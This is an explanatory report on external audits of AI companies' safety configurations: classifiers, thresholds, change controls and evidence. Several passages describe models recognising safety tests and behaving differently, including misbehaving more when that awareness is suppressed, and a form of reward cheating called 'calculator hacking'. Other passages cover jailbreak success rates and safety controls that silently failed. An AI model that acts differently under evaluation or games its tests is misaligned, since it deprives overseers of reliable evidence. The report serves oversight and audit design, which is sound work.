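# External audits of AI governance configurations: what auditors can inspect, what access they need, and what their reports can establish

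## What is an AI governance configuration, and who audits it?

An AI governance configuration is the set of technical settings and written decision rules that determine how a company restricts, monitors, changes and releases an AI model. The model is a trained program, now usually a large language model, that takes in text and produces text or actions. Companies usually add standing instructions, filters, usage limits and logs to the model. They also decide which employees may change these, and write down what must happen before a new version is released. In an external audit, an outside party examines these arrangements and reports whether they meet a stated standard, law or company policy.

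The term has no settled meaning in the literature, so this is a working definition. The closest established practice is software configuration management, the engineering discipline of knowing what a software system consists of and controlling how it changes. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (Quessadda-Vial, 2026) lists the discipline's four traditional activities: identifying the items that make up the system, controlling changes to them, recording their status, and verifying and auditing the result. Quessadda-Vial, who works at the audit and consulting firm PwC, argues that these methods suit source code and release packages better than prompts, tools and AI agents, and that the well-known governance frameworks do not fill the gap. The EU's AI Act and the risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, cover what an organisation should govern and document, but neither prescribes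 a common way to represent the configuration itself. An auditor therefore cannot count on an AI company keeping all its settings and rules in one register, and part of the auditor's job is to find out where they are.

### Three layers

A hypothetical company runs a chatbot with a safety classifier, a separate model that scores requests or answers and blocks or flags those above a set threshold. The company uses it to detect requests about making pathogens.

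The threshold belongs to the layer of **runtime settings**, which act while the model is in use. This layer also includes the system prompt (instructions the company places ahead of every conversation), the permissions that determine which outside tools the model may use, the routing of requests between models, rate limits and logging. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside scrutiny of the companies with the most capable models, adds others, including the databases a model searches, its memory of earlier conversations and the thresholds at which monitoring raises an alarm.

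Tool permissions matter most for agents, which are programs that can take actions and are usually driven by a language model. The system studied in *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) checks every action before it runs and either allows it, denies it, or holds it for human approval. It then records the request, the outcome of each rule and the version of the policy in force. Typical rules in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) require an agent to get approval before emailing someone outside a trusted list or rewriting a code repository's history, and to escalate payments above a limit. Because such rules change an agent's behavior without changing its model, *Policy Cards* (2025), a proposal for machine-readable rules, treats them as an integral part of the agent.

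**Operating controls** are the arrangements people use to manage the settings. (A control is any single measure meant to prevent or detect a harm or a breach of policy.) In the invented case, three named engineers may change the classifier's threshold, a colleague must approve each change, and someone on duty reads flagged conversations within an hour. An auditor can't see these controls by inspecting the threshold, and the written procedure may not show whether staff follow them. Auditors use the term "operating effectiveness" to mean that a control worked as designed throughout a period, as opposed to being well designed on paper. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) argue in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that the main advantage of auditing at this level is realism, because the auditor examines live systems and can find out, for example, whether the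 logs capture the interactions that matter.

**Decision rules** set out what the company may release, who can grant exceptions and who handles disputed cases. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) gives a hypothetical release gate. If a new version's toxicity score exceeds a limit, or the share of misuse it blocks falls below a minimum, the release pipeline stops it and restores the last version that passed. The safety lead must then sign off on the fix and the repeated test. The company registers its limits in advance, and anyone who later changes one must justify the change in writing. The leading developers put their most consequential decision rules in a frontier AI framework, a written policy for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks from their most capable models.

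Gomez and colleagues instead sort audits into model, system and governance levels, and place the reliability of classifiers at the model level. Brundage and colleagues use three "lenses": models and systems, computing hardware, and governance. In any such scheme, a single safeguard can fall under several headings. For example, the pathogen classifier's ability to recognise a dangerous request is a property of a trained model, the score at which it blocks is a setting, and the right to change that score is an operating control. An auditor who examines only one of these can assess it correctly and still misjudge the company's risk.

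The layers also change at different rates. Committees and escalation routes rarely change, as Gomez and colleagues observe, but an engineer can change a threshold in minutes. Configuration drift is change in the settings after an audit, so that the audit's conclusions no longer describe the system in use. In examples from Brundage and colleagues, the model stays the same but the company switches on a new tool, relaxes a filter, replaces a classifier, or changes the routing for some users or at some hours of the day. They expect that a sound conclusion can become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks". They also use the term when an audit examined a test installation that never matched the one customers use. That is a different problem, because the settings may not have changed since the audit.

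### The parts of an audit

Accountants defined the parts of an audit long before anyone wanted to audit AI. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) lists them in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), its standard for engagements that concern something other than past financial results. Such an engagement needs three parties, a subject matter, suitable criteria, sufficient and appropriate evidence, and a written report with a conclusion.

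The parties to an audit are the company responsible for what the auditor examines, the auditor, and the readers who will rely on the report. The company may be one of the readers, but not the only one. Readers may come from inside the organisation. *The five elements*, a guide from ICAEW, the English and Welsh accountants' institute, describes a case in which management runs the operations and the board of the same organisation reads the report. For an AI company, the readers might also include regulators, business customers, insurers and investors, who do not all want to know the same thing.

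The IAASB accepts as subject matter both "systems and processes", such as internal controls or an IT system, and "behavior", such as corporate governance or compliance with rules. A governance configuration has elements of both. The board also requires a subject that the auditor can identify and measure consistently, and a company that cannot list its own settings will have trouble meeting that requirement.

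Criteria are the benchmarks the auditor uses to judge what is there. The IAASB says they should be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and it rules out vague descriptions of expectations. For example, "The filter should be reasonably strict" would be too vague. "The filter must block at least 95 per cent of the requests in a named test set, and two people must approve any change to it" gives different auditors a fair chance of reaching the same answer. Laws and published standards can serve as criteria, and so can the company's own policies, which ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) lists as possible criteria.

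A company that writes its own criteria can write easy ones. Brundage and colleagues imagine a developer whose only claim is that it "thought about safety before deploying this system". An auditor could confirm that claim without telling the reader anything useful, so they want auditors to judge companies against outside standards and good industry practice as well as against their own claims. Accountants' rules also offer some protection, because the IAASB's standard requires the auditor to decide whether the criteria are suitable. Under that standard, criteria are incomplete if they omit something likely to affect the readers' decisions.

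Evidence has to be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality, and collecting more may not make up for poor quality. For the pathogen classifier, the auditor might collect the log of threshold changes, the related approvals, and a sample of flagged conversations that shows when someone read each one. The IAASB ranks watching a control in operation above asking people about it.

The conclusion comes with a degree of assurance, which is how much confidence readers should have in it. In a "reasonable assurance" engagement, the auditor gives a positive opinion, for instance that the company followed its change procedure. In a "limited assurance" engagement, the auditor does less work and reports only whether anything came to light that suggests otherwise. Conclusions about processes ordinarily cover only the period examined, not whether the process will keep working. Drift exposes this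 long-standing limit, which matters more at an AI company because so much can change in the week after the report.

### Evaluations, red-team tests, certificates and internal audits

An evaluator measures what a model or system does, for example by sending a thousand dangerous requests to the chatbot and finding that the classifier stops 962. To reach a verdict, an auditor would also need to know what rate the company's policy required (say, 95 per cent), whether customers were using the same classifier at the same threshold, and whether anyone had lowered the threshold without approval. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any measurement or analysis of a system or organisation and "verification" for checking whether a particular claim is true. Their audits combine the two and add criteria and a stated level of assurance. They use "assessment" to cover evaluations, verification and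 audits.

A red-team test is an attack that the company has invited. It resembles the penetration test, an older practice in computer security in which hired testers look for unexpected ways in and combine small weaknesses instead of working down a checklist. A successful attack proves that a hole exists, but a failed one proves much less, because the results depend on the attackers' skill. Neither result shows whether the right person approved a change to a filter. Brundage and colleagues propose making adversarial testing a core part of audits that deal with misuse and security, with the red team's findings as one piece of the evidence.

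An organisation is certified when an independent body audits it against a published standard and issues a certificate. ISO classes this as a third-party audit, along with audits required by a law or regulator. A customer's audit of its supplier is a second-party audit. The value of a certificate depends on the scope of its standard. Leading AI developers hold security certifications, in which Gomez and colleagues include ISO certificates and SOC 2, a common type of auditor's report on a service company's controls. But in December 2025 they found little evidence that outside assurance of any kind covered company-wide governance or compliance with frontier AI frameworks.

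Internal audit is the practice most similar to external audit. ISO's definition of an audit, which the European Union Agency for Railways reproduces on its page *Audit*, requires auditors who are not responsible for what they examine, but they can belong to the same organisation. An internal audit team meets this requirement by reporting directly to the board instead of to the managers whose work it checks. Gomez and colleagues point out that such a team should, by design, have unrestricted access to internal information, which few outsiders get. However, people outside the company will usually not see the team's reports and have little reason to trust that it is independent.

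The Abu Dhabi company G42 promises yearly internal and external audits in its frontier AI framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the internal promise at 25 per cent, because those audits would "verify compliance with our policy" and might never consider whether the policy identifies the right risks or whether the controls work. It scores the external promise at 90 per cent. Yet G42 describes the external audits in nearly the same words, as a check of compliance with its framework, so the same objection seems to apply, because using external auditors does not broaden the scope that G42 has set.

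### Why companies need outsiders at all

Companies could instead publish their configurations and let anyone check them, but some details ought to stay secret. Publishing a threshold, or a full account of how the company tests its filter, would help the people the filter is meant to stop. Brundage and colleagues note that developers already withhold details of their threat models for chemical and biological weapons for such reasons. Other details are trade secrets, and many mean little to readers without the expertise to interpret them. Financial auditors handle the same problem by reading confidential records and publishing a conclusion that others can use.

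The other alternative is to let companies judge themselves. Brundage and colleagues call this "checking their own homework" and think it has worked poorly in other industries. They cite the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which came after regulators had left too much of the plane's certification to the manufacturer. An AI developer has a conflict of interest because it loses money and ground to competitors if it finds its own safeguards inadequate. Its safety teams can come under pressure to narrow their work or sign off early. A milder problem is that colleagues who have built something together tend to stop voicing doubts about it.

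It is harder to say how much outsiders improve matters. Brundage and colleagues report that government institutes in the UK and the US found safety problems in models before release, and that the developers then fixed them. This supports outside testing, but it is weaker evidence for auditing settings, approvals and release rules, which is a different activity with a much shorter history at AI companies. Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that test or certify AI systems and could expect more work if the proposal succeeded.

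At the end of 2025, nobody audited most of the configuration. Brundage and colleagues wrote then that frontier AI auditing in their sense did not yet exist. The outsiders were mostly evaluators, including the government institutes as well as METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous abilities and deception. Few of them looked at how a company runs its controls. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the job mainly to private auditors. They argue that governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep pace with the technology, and that no single institution should hold all the oversight power. Governments would set minimum requirements, accredit the auditors and punish negligent work. Without these measures, Brundage and colleagues fear "compliance theater". Demand for auditors is about to rise, because six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed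 with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026).

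## How does auditing a configuration differ from auditing a model?

A configuration auditor examines the restrictions around a model by reading the settings and the records of who changed them, whereas a model auditor questions the trained model itself to learn how it behaves on inputs that nobody can list in full.

| | Model audit | Configuration audit |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The behavior of a trained model | Runtime settings, operating controls and decision rules |
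| Evidence | Samples of outputs, sometimes with measurements of the model's internal activity | Current values, change logs, approvals, observation of staff, and tests of what each control catches |
| Rate of change | None until the company retrains or replaces the model | Minutes for a threshold, perhaps years for a committee |
| Conclusion | An estimate of how often something happens on inputs like those tested | A fact about a date or period, plus an estimate of each control's effect |

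An auditor can read a threshold in a configuration exactly, but has to sample a model's behavior. If a model gives no harmful answers to 1,000 test requests, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of harmful answers is below about 0.3 per cent. That allows up to about 3,000 harmful answers in a million requests, and it applies only to requests of the kind tested.

Even when an auditor knows exactly what a setting is, learning what it does still requires sampling.

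### A looser threshold in front of the same model

The figures in this example are invented. The chatbot company's pathogen classifier blocks any request that scores 0.5 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. At that threshold it misses 5 per cent of harmful requests, which just meets the company's rule that it must catch at least 95 per cent. Users complain that the classifier also blocks biology homework, so an engineer raises the threshold to 0.8, and it now misses 20 per cent of harmful requests.

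Suppose a change to a model's filter lets through 2,000 of every 10,000 harmful requests instead of 500. If the model refuses nine in ten of those, it answers 200 instead of 50. Users receive four times as many harmful answers, but the model hasn't changed, so an auditor who tests it without the filter will get the same result before and after.

An auditor who reads only the settings does little better. The log shows that the threshold went from 0.5 to 0.8, when it changed and who approved it. It doesn't show the fourfold increase, because the effect of a 0.8 threshold depends on the scores this classifier gives to actual requests. The auditor needs the log to identify the change and a set of labelled test requests to measure its effect.

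An auditor could instead skip the log and test the whole system, filter included. In this example, a hundred harmful requests would usually be enough to tell a 5 per cent miss rate from a 20 per cent one. Smaller changes are harder to find, because the number of samples that is enough to detect a difference in outputs grows with the inverse square of that difference. A change a tenth as large may therefore take a hundred times as many. According to *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026), for any finite set of output tests that a deployment passes, there is a differently configured deployment that also passes them all. This result shows only that such a deployment exists, not that an honest company is likely to end up with one, so it matters more where someone has a motive to hide a change.

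### The same threshold in front of a new model

The company can also update the model without changing the settings, and the old threshold may then no longer fit. This is a particular danger for probes, which are small classifiers that use a model's internal activity as input instead of the text of the request.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes on public models and set each threshold to flag 1 per cent of harmless prompts. They then replaced each model with its successor without changing the probe or threshold. In 10 of 18 comparisons the false-alarm rate at least doubled, and in the worst it rose from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent. Updating Mistral-7B-Instruct from version 0.1 to version 0.2 instead reduced the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught, from 73.8 to 36.5 per cent. An auditor checking only the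 filter's settings would have missed these failures, because the settings had not changed.

AUROC, a common quality measure, would not have helped either. It is the chance that a classifier scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one (1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing). In the Mistral case it fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. An update can shift nearly all the scores together, which leaves their order intact but moves many of them across the old threshold.

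Resetting the threshold takes little work. Shire and Kim ran a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and reset the threshold on the new scores, which brought the false-alarm rate back to its target. But an auditor then has to check the stored prompts too. When Shire and Kim slipped ten well-chosen harmful prompts into a set of 1,000, the reset filter caught fewer than 2 per cent of harmful prompts. Who may edit the stored prompts is a matter of operating controls, which a test of the model would not cover.

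*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) goes further and recommends retraining such classifiers with every model update. Its evidence comes from artificial disturbances added to a model's internal representations, whereas Shire and Kim used real releases and found that a new threshold was often enough. After one update, though, detection stayed below its old level even with the threshold reset. These results are all from small public models, and a filter that reads only the text of a request wouldn't fail in this way.

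### Four abstraction errors

In both threshold examples, an auditor could judge the whole company's risk from only a partial or simplified object. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four kinds.

**Portfolio blindness** means auditing a developer's most visible or best-behaved system and assuming it represents the rest. A developer may also have previews for partners, versions tuned for one customer, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. In 2026 OpenAI paused the internal deployment of a new model built for long tasks after a series of incidents. An auditor who had examined only the company's public chatbot could have written an accurate report on it and still missed the problem.

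**Configuration drift** can be hard to notice from outside because the product's name often stays the same. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found from DeepSeek's release notes that the company used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten successive releases over nineteen months. The same name can also cover different systems on the same day. Microsoft's Azure service applies a default content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own programming interface does not. Ferrara argues that even compressing a model to run on cheaper hardware changes the deployed system, and can make it measurably more biased although it passes the usual tests.

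Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine developers they studied published enough for an outsider to confirm that the system in service was the one evaluated for safety. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* found the same for 13 providers, six of them hosting companies. Both studies relied on public documents, so an auditor with inside access might be able to confirm this, for instance by comparing change logs with the running system.

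**Rules that each pass review can still be unsafe in combination.** At a hypothetical company, one rule lets an agent search internal files and another lets it post to the public website. Each rule passed its own review, but together they let the agent publish a confidential file. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion from its own incidents, writing that developers must also ask "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" A bad result for the model alone, however, can exaggerate the danger. Brundage and colleagues note that strong controls may keep the risk low even when a model has a worrying tendency, such as deceiving users.

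Finally, a company may have **strong product security and weak internal security**. Its public service checks passwords, limits usage and watches for abuse, but the servers that store the model's weights are poorly protected. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the public product's filters and settings. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier developers have had AI research secrets stolen.

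They conclude that auditors should judge the company as a whole, though they admit this is hard. A narrower audit is still legitimate if the auditors report what they left out. A configuration auditor can make all four mistakes as easily as a model tester can, for example by reading all of one product's settings and none of another's.

### What a system prompt can prove

Some settings are written in plain language, such as a system prompt that tells a model not to help anyone make a weapon. Any auditor can understand that instruction, but *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) argues that this readability can mislead. The wording shows what the developer intends, but it doesn't establish what the model will do.

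They argue that the effect of an instruction varies with its phrasing, the length of the conversation, the task and the model. People understand "be truthful" through shared social meanings, whereas a model responds to patterns from its training. They also argue that a company could show a regulator an exemplary prompt while using further training to make the model behave differently. A regulator that approved the prompt would then be certifying the intent expressed in it rather than the model's performance.

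The article draws on *Prompt Governance?*, the same team's review of 287 papers (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026). Some of the papers report that explicit safety instructions make unsafe answers less frequent. Others report that models lose track of instructions in long conversations, or obey lower-priority instructions more reliably than higher-priority ones. The review collects these claims but can't settle which are right. The papers also date from 2022 to 2025, so many concern models that companies have since replaced. Still, the review is enough to show that an auditor shouldn't assume an instruction works. It also found that US procurement rules come close to making that assumption, because vendors may offer their system prompts as evidence of ideological neutrality and the rules don't clearly require anyone to test the prompts' effect.

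Of the other settings, this applies least to permissions. If sound ordinary software denies an agent access to the payment system, the agent can't pay anyone, however it interprets its instructions. Thresholds are an intermediate case. Software applies them exactly, but what they catch can change. Shire and Kim's Mistral probe caught half as much at the same threshold after an update.

There is a good case for reading even prompts, and one of the article's own examples supports it. In 2025 an unauthorised change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to make false claims about a "white genocide". Testers who happened to ask about the right subject could have found the false claims, but they would have needed the change record to learn that an edit to the prompt had caused them and that nobody with authority had approved it. Neumann and colleagues accept much of this. They want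 developers to document each version of a prompt, the reason for every change and who approved it, along with evidence of how reliably the prompt works, but they don't accept the text alone as sufficient evidence.

### Models that recognise a test

Models have become good at recognising tests, which complicates the obvious remedy of testing their behavior directly. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish transcripts of safety and capability tests from transcripts of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on AUROC, and the newest model from each of the closed developers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) did best in its family. The researchers prompted the models to make this distinction, so the experiment didn't show whether models suspect tests unprompted or act on their suspicions.

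Other experiments suggest that some models do behave differently when they recognize a test. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, describes experiments in which researchers found patterns of internal activity associated with test awareness and steered models toward or away from them. It reports that awareness can lead a model to aim at passing the test, but can also make it more willing to comply with a harmful request, because nothing real seems to be at stake. A test can therefore understate or overstate the risk. In a related experiment, Anthropic suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved more, according to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* by Apollo Research's Marius Hobbhahn.

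The evidence is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behavior. That may be compatible with the other results, since a model can recognize a test without saying so. The same paper reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

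Auditors may even reveal who they are to the model. Coding tools such as Claude Code put the user's email address where the model can see it. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found that models can respond differently, for instance by becoming less suspicious of potentially harmful requests, when the user seems to be a well-known AI researcher or to work for certain AI organisations. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average, but an auditor who logs in under her own name can't assume she is getting the same answers as a customer.

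Reading a configuration avoids this problem, because a threshold doesn't change when an auditor looks at it. But the staff who manage the configuration can still prepare for the auditor's visit, and a company could show the auditor settings that its customers never get.

### How far records of real use help

Auditors can use real conversations to get around models' ability to detect tests. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute used its own staff's coding sessions for comparison. The institute distinguishes between suspicion caused by the task and suspicion caused by an artificial environment. If the task itself makes a model suspect a test, it will also do so in real use, so the result may still be representative. Suspicion caused by an artificial environment is a more serious problem.

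In the largest trial, OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They cut each conversation off just before one of the model's replies, had an unreleased model write that reply instead, and counted the misbehavior. After release they counted again in real traffic. Signs of test awareness were about as common in the replayed conversations as in real use, and much rarer than in traditional tests. The method correctly predicted the direction of change in 92 per cent of comparable cases where the rate of a behavior changed by at least half, against 54 per cent for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

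The method was less accurate at predicting the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one, though it did better on most behaviors whose rates had changed substantially. Its worst forecast was for a form of cheating that OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Even at that rate, a test of 1,000 conversations would have about a 70 per cent chance of containing no cases, so large samples of real use are still worth having.

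But in these samples, Williams and colleagues left out groups that an auditor might most want to examine: business customers, OpenAI's own employees, outside developers who use its programming interface, and users of its coding agent. Applying a conclusion drawn from the remaining conversations to the whole company would be a case of portfolio blindness.

Experts also disagree about what such records can show. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the AI research nonprofit Transluce and co-wrote the study of user awareness, replied that random samples of real use don't help anyone anticipate new problems. Both points seem right, because traffic records are good evidence about common behavior under the controls then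 in force but poor evidence about a rare attack that nobody has tried yet. Williams and colleagues keep traditional stress tests for rare harms.

Conversation records alone do not show why behavior changed. At OpenAI, misbehavior rates often varied more during a single model's deployment than they changed when the next model replaced it. The researchers could not cleanly separate the causes, partly because the company had updated its system prompts during that time. An auditor would need a dated history of the configuration to interpret the conversations.

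### When each audit is needed

When a model is new or retrained, the auditor has to audit it and measure every filter that depends on it again, even if no setting has changed. If the company keeps the model but changes a threshold, a tool or a permission, earlier tests of the bare model remain valid. The auditor still has to check who approved the change, measure the new setting's effect, and test the whole system again if the change gives the model new powers.

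Only a configuration audit can show who approved a change, because the model's outputs don't contain that information. But an auditor has to test the model itself to learn what it would do if a filter failed, or if someone stole the weights and ran them without one.

For most questions about risk in use, an auditor needs to examine both the configuration and the model. Anthropic names two conditions that affect how much a worrying result from one of its model audits should change estimates of the danger in deployment. A similar situation must be plausible in real use, and the model must behave in the audit as it would outside it. A configuration audit can help assess the first by establishing which tools, permissions and instructions the model actually has. It can't settle the second, which has to be judged from how realistic the tests are and from records of real use.

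Ferrara recommends recording the precision and configuration of any compressed model that evaluators test. This advice would suit any model audit, because without that record the next auditor cannot compare the tested system with the one customers are using.

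## What can an auditor inspect, and what does each piece of evidence show?

An auditor can ask whether any given control is well designed, whether it is switched on, whether it worked throughout the audit period, and whether it reduces the harm it was meant to address. Each question is harder to answer than the one before.

Financial auditors have long tested a control's design separately from its operating effectiveness. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US-listed companies, requires both tests in *AS 2201*, its standard for auditing financial controls. Under that standard, a control is well designed if it would achieve its purpose when competent people with the right authority carry it out as prescribed. The two tests are largely sufficient for a control such as a second signature on large payments, because anyone can work out what the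 signature should catch. For a safety classifier, an auditor also has to measure its effect. The auditor must separately check that the classifier is on, because one setting can turn it off for only some users.

A "yes" to one question doesn't imply a "yes" to the next. In some of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Claude was supposed to have no internet access and was told so in its instructions. Anthropic later disclosed that a misconfiguration had left the model connected to the open internet. Equifax, a US credit-reporting company, had risk registers and incident-handling policies before its 2017 data breach, but Gomez and colleagues note that it left known vulnerabilities unpatched and that attackers exploited them. A control can also run all the time and still lose much of its value, as Shire and Kim's Mistral probe did after a model update.

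### One claim, traced through the four questions

In this invented example, a company tells its customers that "every biology request is screened, and flagged cases are reviewed within 24 hours".

To judge the design, the auditor reads the written policy and the system's design document, then interviews the engineer responsible for the classifier. Anthropic has published such a document for its ASL-3 safeguards, the stricter protections it applies to some of its more capable models. It covers real-time classifiers, later monitoring, access controls and a bug bounty, with a separate analysis of how well the safeguards work.

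The word "biology" makes the invented claim hard to audit. The company can't know that a request concerns biology until something has read it, so on a strict reading the classifier must score every request. If the claim covers only the requests that the classifier recognises as biology, it can never be false, and an auditor can't use it as a criterion. What the classifier counts as biology can also change. Anthropic retrained the biology classifier for its Fable 5 model to trigger on far fewer harmless requests, and after a change like that an auditor can't compare the number of flagged cases with earlier figures.

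The design document should also specify when the 24 hours begin, what a reviewer must do before closing a case, and whether the software blocks a request or lets it through when the classifier doesn't respond. The auditor then does a walkthrough, following one flagged request from the user's message to the reviewer's decision and asking each person involved what the procedure requires. The PCAOB considers walkthroughs ordinarily sufficient for judging design.

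An export of the live settings shows whether the classifier is on, but only for the systems the export covers. The auditor therefore needs a list of every route by which a request can reach the model, including the app, the API, partners' products, staff tools and contractors' platforms. She can then run a live test of each route by sending a harmless message that the classifier should flag and checking that the message arrives in the review queue.

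Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), an account of the company's August risk report. Roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms, which generated about 133 million exchanges. A flag intended only for internal use had switched the blocking off, and Anthropic missed the gap for eleven months. An auditor who exported only the public chatbot's settings would have missed it too.

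To find out whether screening worked throughout the period, the auditor compares logs from two systems that don't depend on each other. Suppose the invented company's billing system counted 60 million requests in a quarter, but the classifier's log holds only 58.8 million scores. The missing 2 per cent date from three days when the classifier was overloaded and the software let requests through unscored. The auditor could not have found this gap from the classifier's log alone, because it has no entries for requests that never reached the classifier. Anthropic's flag had a similar effect, since it switched off logging as well as blocking. Because flagged traffic never reached a reviewer, a report on review times could have shown every review completed on time for the whole eleven months.

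To check the 24-hour promise, the auditor calculates the delays herself from the times when the classifier flagged each case and when someone closed it. The median is three hours. Staff closed 8,910 of the 9,000 cases within 24 hours and the other 90 late. She also reads a sample of closed cases to see whether she would have decided them the same way. Financial auditors have rules for choosing such samples. If one account closed 400 cases in two minutes, she can safely assume that nobody read them.

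If staff reviewed 99 per cent of flagged cases on time, the auditor might reasonably conclude that the review process is effective, because the PCAOB accepts that a control can be effective without working every time. The company's claim is still untrue, because the company promised that staff would review flagged cases within 24 hours and made no allowance for exceptions. The auditor should report these two conclusions separately.

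Answering the last question requires a test with the classifier on and off. The auditor sends 500 harmful biology requests to a copy of the system. With the classifier off, the model refuses most of them but answers 60. With it on, users would receive 9 answers, so the classifier prevents 51 of the 60, or 85 per cent. The classifier flags 475 of the 500 requests, or 95 per cent, but reporting only that figure would overstate its benefit, because a request phrased cleverly enough to get past the model's own refusals is also more likely to get past the classifier.

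Anthropic has published a figure of this type. Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Reports Classifiers Cut Claude Jailbreak Rate from 86% to 4.4%* (2026) reports that the company's classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) from 86 to 4.4 per cent, a reduction of about 95 per cent on the attacks the company used. The classifiers also raised costs and made the model refuse more harmless requests, and two kinds of attack still worked. An auditor would want these drawbacks and a description of the attacks alongside the headline figure.

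Measuring the benefit of the 24-hour review is harder. If the classifier flags a request without blocking it, the user may have had the answer for most of a day before anyone reviews the request. The review can then help only by stopping what the user does next. The auditor could test this by sending suspicious requests from an account she controls and seeing whether staff suspend it. Neither test can measure how many real attacks the company has prevented.

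A failed control also does not prove that harm occurred. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people sent during the affected months, and it marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. The Next Web reports that staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly good evidence, though it depends on one model's ability to spot dangerous biology and on the company's reading of its own records. Anthropic also concluded that other such gaps were now more likely to exist, and it raised its February risk rating from "very low" to "low".

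### An inventory of the evidence

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) sorts an auditor's sources into four tiers. Structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, describe how a company intends to govern itself. Procedural sources describe its processes, operational sources come from watching and questioning staff, and technical sources include logs and live tests. More revealing sources tend to be more confidential, which is why access to them is a matter for negotiation and law. The paper's "minimalist" option uses only structural sources, so it could provide some evidence about design but almost none about the other three questions.

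| Item | What it shows | What it cannot show | How it can mislead without dishonesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies and design documents | What the company intends, and who is responsible | Whether anyone follows them | A list of possible safeguards reads like a list of promises |
| Exported settings | The values in force at the moment of export | Earlier values, or what a setting catches | The export covers one product and omits an override elsewhere |
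| Change histories | Who changed a setting, when, and with whose approval | Changes that bypassed the recording system | The threshold stays the same while a retrained classifier behaves differently |
| Permission lists | Who is able to change a setting | Who has actually changed it | The list names employees but omits automated systems and shared accounts |
| Alert queues and review times | How fast staff closed the cases that reached them | Cases that never reached the queue, or the quality of the review | A good average hides a few very late cases |
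| Release and exception records | Who approved a release or a departure from the rules, and why | Exceptions that nobody wrote down | An approval written afterwards looks like one given in advance |
| Incident reports | Failures that someone noticed, and the response | Failures that nobody noticed | A company that improves its detection reports more incidents and looks worse |
| Staff interviews | How people understand their work and do it | Whether the control is effective | People describe a normal day, or the procedure as they learned it |
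| Tests with a control on and off | The control's effect on the requests tested | Its effect on attacks that the testers did not think of | The test copy differs from the live system |

Readers can mistake the safeguards listed in a policy for commitments. An appendix to OpenAI's framework lists safeguards for models with "High" capability, but calls them "potential safeguards" and says the list is not definitive. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave OpenAI 50 per cent for precisely defined measures, partly because the company made no explicit commitment to implement them. The framework does require OpenAI to have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before it deploys such a model. An auditor can hold the company to that requirement, but can't fault it for leaving out one of the listed examples.

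Control catalogues list what an auditor should ask for when inspecting the other records. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) is a long example from an industry body, written for companies that develop and distribute AI models. For change histories, it directs the auditor to pick recent or risky changes, such as a change to a safety filter, and follow each from start to finish. The auditor should find an approved change record, the linked versions of code and data, test results compared with the previous version, and a release that matches the approval. This is a good test because it reveals a gap at any step. For example, the company would need to explain why a filter went live before the date of its approval.

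Under the guidelines, an auditor reviewing permissions should get the complete list of people and automated systems that can modify a model or its safety settings, check the script that produced the list, compare the list with the company's identity system, and test whether someone without permission is really unable to make a change. Even a complete list of those who may edit a safeguard can miss people who are able to avoid it. For example, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes controls Anthropic is building to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, which wouldn't require editing any safeguard.

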